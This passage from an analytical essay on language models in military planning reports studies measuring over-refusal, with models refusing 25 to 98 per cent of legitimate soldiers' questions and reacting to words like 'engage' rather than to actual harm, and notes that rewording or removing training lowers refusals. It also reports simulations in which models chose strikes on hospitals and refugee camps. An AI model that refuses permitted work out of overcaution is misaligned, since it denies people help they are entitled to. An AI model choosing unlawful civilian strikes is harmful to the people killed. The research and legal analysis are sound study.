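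No one seems to have published a repeat of Payne's tournament with newer models. The closest work is a set of simulations by Leo Keay, described in *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, an article from the British defence think tank RUSI. Keay used more realistic scenarios, including a war over Taiwan in 2030, and ran hundreds of repetitions. He gave the model military doctrine and historical cases, and required it to weigh escalation against restraint. Nuclear use usually came when a country was about to lose a conventional campaign, and it mostly stayed limited. The most common endings were stalemates, pauses and bargaining.

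Keay names no model and gives no figures, so nobody can compare his results closely with Payne's. He also built consideration of restraint into his procedure, which may explain part of the difference. If so, the instructions given to a model could matter as much as the model itself, and an army that buys one would have to test the whole system it plans to use.

### Strikes on civilians in simulated conflicts

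Payne's ladder ranks actions by intensity and shows little about who gets killed. Drinkall (2025) measured that more directly in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, using a simulation adapted from Rivera and colleagues. He tested GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1, an open model from Meta. In each simulation, one model played six countries in an air conflict for 14 turns, and each country took up to three actions a turn from a list of 30. He ran 30 simulations for each model, set in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe or the Middle East.

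The list included strikes on five military targets, five dual-use targets such as bridges and power stations, and five civilian targets: an airport, a refugee camp, a religious gathering, a hospital and a residential city. Deliberately attacking a civilian target breaks the rule of distinction. Drinkall estimated the deaths from a strike on each dual-use and civilian target by averaging the death tolls of three real attacks from the past ten years. A bridge counted as 5 deaths, a railway station as 30 and a hospital as 210. He based this measure on the American casualty cut-off value, though his measure records the harm a model accepted rather than limiting it.

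All three models attacked civilian targets, with breach rates between 16.7 and 66.7 per cent. LLaMA-3.1 chose an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, and Gemini-2.5 chose 0.90. Expected deaths per dual-use or civilian strike averaged 28.4 for LLaMA-3.1 and 17.6 for Gemini-2.5. Across the models, this average rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

Six countries taking three actions on each of 14 turns could take up to 252 actions, so LLaMA-3.1's civilian strikes were at least 1.4 per cent of its actions. If each turn is a day, that is more than three attacks on places like hospitals or refugee camps in a two-week war. The averages can also hide the worst cases. A simulation with ten strikes on bridges and one on a hospital averages about 24 deaths per strike, which is lower than LLaMA-3.1's overall figure. Drinkall therefore also recorded the most harmful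 strike in each simulation.

The figures for expected deaths are rough because they leave out warnings, the time of day and how many people live nearby. Drinkall presents them only as a way to compare models. The study also has no human players, but this matters less than in Payne's study, because a strike on a refugee camp as such is unlawful no matter how often human officers would have ordered one.

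An army could prevent these violations by deleting the five civilian targets from the list, but the dual-use targets would remain, and those require a judgement about proportionality. Deletion would also be harder with a system that writes its own plans, because there would be no complete list of targets.

### From playing a president to advising one

P. W. Singer, who writes about technology and war, argues in AI Frontiers that studies like Payne's examine a situation that will not arise. He thinks political leaders are too confident in their own judgement to hand the most important decision of their lives to a machine, or to follow its advice when they disagree, and that authoritarian leaders are even less likely to give up control. He also cites a study of more than 9,000 requests for AI projects from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. In his view, AI makes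 nuclear war more likely in other ways, by fuelling an arms race, misleading leaders and giving them less time to respond.

Payne says that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions, which is a convincing reply to anyone who expects one to launch missiles. He justifies the research by the models' growing use for analysis and advice, including in choices well below the nuclear level.

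Singer's argument is less reassuring about the staff work that comes before a decision, because a president's self-confidence does not protect it. Drinkall describes Thunderforge, an American project in which language models would help draft operations plans and test them in automated war games, starting with commands in Europe and the Indo-Pacific. A leader who would never obey a machine may still choose from three plans that officers prepared with one. If the software behaves as the models did in Payne's game, none of the three plans will include a concession, and the leader may not notice the omission.

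## Language models that refuse military requests, and the Anthropic case

Language models can help officers write plans, but they can also refuse to help. Many models refuse to answer questions about ambushes or explosives, even when a soldier has a lawful reason to ask. In 2026 this behaviour became part of a legal dispute between Anthropic, which makes Claude, and the US Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself.

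### How a trained refusal works

Unlike a prohibition in Arkin's ethical governor, a trained refusal has no written condition that an officer can read. During training, developers reward a model for declining certain requests, and it becomes more likely to decline similar ones. Nobody wrote down the patterns that determine which requests count as similar, so the model can refuse a request in one wording and fulfill it in another. Developers can only estimate how often this happens by testing.

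The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes three layers of protection in the public version of Claude. Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions, runs separate software that detects harmful use and can sometimes intervene, and requires customers to agree to a usage policy. Anthropic can rewrite the policy or switch off the monitoring software without changing the model, but a trained refusal is part of the model and remains wherever it is deployed.

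### Why one test found 98 per cent and another under 2

FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, tested 31 public models and 3 military ones. US Army veterans, one with 20 years in the special forces, wrote 221 questions without help from AI. The questions had to be realistic and common, but also ones that a model was likely to classify as unsafe. Outright refusal rates ranged from 25.8 per cent for DeepSeek R1 to 98.2 per cent for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, and the median public model refused 64.6 per cent.

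The researchers work for EdgeRunner AI, which makes military models, so they have a commercial interest in showing that public models refuse too much. But one of the company's own models refused 96.7 per cent of the questions, and the OpenAI model it came from refused 97 per cent. Someone with full access to a model can remove much of its tendency to refuse.

Their paper appeared in March. Two months later, Johns, Jin and colleagues (2026) reported in *ARMOR 2025* that 15 of 21 models had refused none of 519 questions, and that the other six had refused no more than 1.7 per cent.

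| | Veterans' questions | ARMOR 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Soldiers' requests that a model may consider unsafe | US law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics regulations |
| Form of answer | Written by the model | A choice of A, B or C |
| Highest refusal rate | 98.2% | 1.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 94.7% | 0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 25.8% | 1.3% |

Both teams tested GPT-5 Mini and DeepSeek R1, so the gap can be explained by their questions but not by their choice of models. One ARMOR question describes a strike that would probably kill 15 civilians and asks what limits it, and the correct option restates the proportionality rule. Another concerns a general's financial disclosure form. Models answer by picking a letter, which reveals nothing dangerous. Johns and colleagues also reviewed the questions by hand to keep out violence, so that keywords would not trigger refusals.

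Neither result shows how often a model would refuse a soldier in ordinary use, because the veterans chose questions they expected to cause trouble. If 5 per cent of a soldier's requests were like theirs, even Nova 2 Lite would refuse only about 5 per cent of all requests, assuming it answered the rest. Those refusals could still be serious if the requests were urgent.

FitzGerald and colleagues also had other models write 1,500 variations on the veterans' questions. Every model tested refused a smaller share of these, and for Command R+ the rate fell from 80.8 to 30.1 per cent. The variations changed the content as well as the wording, so this doesn't isolate the effect of wording. The comparison is cleaner for Grok 4.1 Fast, which refused 41.6 per cent of the veterans' questions when it answered directly and 83.3 per cent of the same questions when it reasoned first.

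### Whether refusing to answer is restraint

A model that refuses a question withholds information rather than force, and a soldier may need that information to protect people. FitzGerald and colleagues point out that troops have to understand how terrorists operate to defend against them.

Developers have a moral reason for such refusals. The developer of a public model cannot know whether a question about a bomb comes from a bomb-disposal student or a bomber, so it may accept many needless refusals to avoid helping one attacker. On a closed military network, nearly everyone who asks is a soldier or an official, so most of this reason no longer applies, but the model will keep refusing unless somebody retrains it.

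Some of the measurements suggest that models react more to the subject of a question than to any harm an answer could do. FitzGerald and colleagues had OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b write another 1,047 questions, many of which have no possible answer. One asks about the weaknesses of "the carrier's" electronic warfare equipment without saying which carrier. When the researchers put these questions to the same model, it refused 98.9 per cent of them on grounds of safety or policy, and never because it lacked the information.

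In ARMOR 2025, Claude 3.5 Haiku and LLaMA 3 8B declined some questions about weapons control status, the orders that set when a unit may fire. Johns and colleagues think words like "engage" and "hostile intent" triggered the refusals. A soldier who asked one of these questions to check whether he had to hold his fire would have received no help.

A better test might use requests like these two invented ones. In the first, a medic asks in graphic language how mines injure people, so that she can treat them. In the second, an officer politely asks for a bus timetable to move all the men of a captured village to a quarry, where his unit will shoot them. A model with something like restraint would answer the medic and refuse the officer, whatever words they used. A model that reacts to violent vocabulary might refuse the medic, and might help the officer if he left out the shooting. A human clerk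 could also miss the purpose of the trip, but might notice that the buses were coming back empty and ask why.

GPT-5.2 refused 95.2 per cent of the veterans' questions but often used tactical nuclear weapons in Payne's crisis simulation, so a high refusal rate is poor evidence of restraint in planning. The two behaviours may still be consistent, because nobody dies in a simulation, while a real person might use the answer to a question about weapons.

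Most of the refusals in these tests therefore look like reactions to subject matter. The tests consist of questions that the researchers considered legitimate, so they measure how often models wrongly refuse, but not how often they would correctly refuse to help with a crime. Anyone judging a language model, or Grimal and Pollard's refusing machine, would need both figures.

### Anthropic's two exceptions

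American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. From March 2025, the Department of War used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, under looser rules than those for the public. The rules allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Judge Rita Lin, who wrote the California court's order, calls the prohibitions "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see directly how the department used the model.

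In autumn 2025, the department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. This objection would weaken as the model improved. His objection to surveillance did not depend on reliability. He argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so surveillance could be lawful and still wrong.

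According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, the department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted was illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. The two sides may therefore have disagreed less about what the military should do than about whether a supplier could hold it to those limits.

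Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, met Anthropic's leaders on 24 February. He called their concerns understandable but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold "any veto power" over the department. He gave the company three days to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would either exclude it as a supply-chain risk or obtain Claude without restrictions under the Defense Production Act, which can compel companies to supply the government. Lin later noted that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential.

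Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products. On 3 March, Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws.

The department also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) says media reports in the court record identified the operation as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January. It is unclear from the record whether the executive objected morally or doubted that Claude could do the job. Amodei told the department that the company had no objection, and the government identified nothing Anthropic had done to stop the use. Still, officers who heard about the remark understandably wondered what would happen in a later operation.

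### Two courts on whether a refusal is manipulation

Anthropic challenged one designation in California and the other before the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. The law at issue in California defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a national security system, maliciously introduce unwanted functions or otherwise subvert it.

On 27 August, Lin ruled that Anthropic did not meet this definition. The department had first argued that the company could disable or alter Claude during an operation. It later backed away from this claim, because Anthropic has no access to a model once the department has installed it. The department also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque. Its only remaining argument specific to Anthropic was that it could no longer trust a company that criticised it so publicly.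 Lin found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its speech and had denied it a fair process. She added that the department was free to choose another supplier.

The D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation two to one on 25 September. The law in that case refers to "any person" rather than an adversary, and covers the risk that someone may "otherwise manipulate" a product in a way that denies or disrupts its function. Anthropic argued that Congress meant acts like sabotage and malicious code, whereas the company openly trains Claude to refuse certain tasks.

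Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, took "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. On that reading, training a model to refuse is manipulation. RedState reports that Katsas considered Anthropic certain to do this, not just a risk. The majority did not doubt the company's "noble intentions", but held that the definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in the Associated Press's *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk*, 2026).

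According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority relied on Anthropic's control over training, the possibility of future updates, and past occasions when Claude had refused government tasks. It did not need to find that Anthropic could access a model already in use. Lin's order describes one such refusal at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the public version of Claude. Anthropic worked with the government to resolve the problem.

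Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* says she thought Anthropic "did fall within" the law's definition of a supply-chain risk, but this must be a slip for "did not", since the majority held that it did. At the hearing in May, she had said she saw no "evidence of maliciousness" and that the department had failed to support its claims, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Her remarks suggest that she saw bad intent as relevant, while the majority did not.

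The majority's reading makes practical sense for a commander. If software refuses a task in the middle of an operation, it hinders the unit equally whether a saboteur or a conscientious developer caused the refusal. But the reading does little to distinguish Anthropic from its competitors, because if training a model to refuse is manipulation, nearly every developer manipulates its models. In the test by FitzGerald and colleagues, the public versions of Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Claude 4.5 Opus refused 33.5 and 45.1 per cent of the veterans' questions, far less than GPT-5.2.

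Anthropic's contract set it apart, and a contract restricts the customer without changing the product. In its request for a rehearing, Anthropic makes the related argument that the ruling turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor". A defender of the ruling could answer that a company willing to allow all lawful uses would presumably also remove a refusal that got in the way, while Anthropic had announced that there were things it would not do. That is a reasonable ground for buying from another company, but it seems a weaker one for applying a law that also bars other contractors from using Claude in their work for the department.

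Both rulings remain in force. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that Lin's injunction still blocks the designation she struck down, while the department can use the other law to keep Anthropic's products out of its contracts. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). By 20 November the court had not decided. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted a rehearing because the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

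The department has not softened its position. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a repost on a partisan site, reports that Under Secretary Emil Michael told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic was "definitely" a supply-chain risk because its terms ruled out uses such as weapons development. RedState, which is no friendlier to the company, says instead that Anthropic permits weapons development.

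### Who should decide what a military model refuses

Anthropic's argument for letting the developer set limits rests mainly on the developer's knowledge of its model. Amodei told the department that the proposed limits came from an understanding of how Claude behaves and fails, and did not second-guess the department's expertise in running operations. A commander may know the district and the enemy, but not how often a model misreads a scene. A company may also decline to sell its work for a purpose it thinks wrong, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

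The argument for leaving control with the commander is that voters can remove a president but not the head of a software company. Hegseth accused "unelected tech executives" of trying to control military operations. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argues that the military faces operational uncertainty when a supplier it depends on reserves control over lawful uses. This worry had some basis. Michael said that Anthropic's leaders had suggested in December that the department could call them in real time to request an exception to one of the limits. That arrangement would work poorly for a unit under missile attack.

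But "all lawful uses" sets a low standard for restraint. The law allows a sniper to shoot a bathing soldier. The government's own lawyers are usually the first to decide whether a use is lawful, and they may interpret the law as narrowly as the Bush administration defined torture. The department can also lift limits it sets for itself.

The complaint that Anthropic has a veto also depends on how many suppliers there are. Lawfare points out that the government needs no extraordinary powers to stop using a vendor. If it can buy a similar model elsewhere, Anthropic's refusal doesn't prevent the military from using AI as it wants, so it doesn't protect anyone for long. Hegseth ordered in January that every contract for AI services must allow any lawful use, so a developer's limits would survive only if several leading companies insisted on them together. Many people would find that more worrying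 than one company's refusal, because a handful of firms would then be setting military policy.

Congress could settle some of this by law. Amodei's argument about surveillance is an argument for legislation, since he says that existing law has not kept up. A statute could bind every supplier and every commander, and would not depend on who ran Anthropic or the Pentagon. So far, judges have had to work with laws that Congress passed for other purposes. Congress passed the one in the California case when it feared that global supply chains had left military networks open to attack. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the D.C. Circuit for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words point to threats different from the one the court found.

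Legislation is slow, however, and members of Congress are no better able than commanders to judge how reliable a model is. It seems sensible for Congress to decide whether the military may use AI for mass surveillance or for killing without human involvement, for developers to say openly what their models cannot yet do safely, and for commanders to decide the rest. Few people would say that a parachute maker who refuses to sell a doubtful batch has a veto over the air force, and a developer that refuses to supply a model for a task it would probably get wrong is acting in the same way.

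Until Congress acts, the limits depend on contracts, which are weak because the company has to trust the department to comply. Anthropic was in this position for about a year, while its contract prohibited two uses of Claude Gov.
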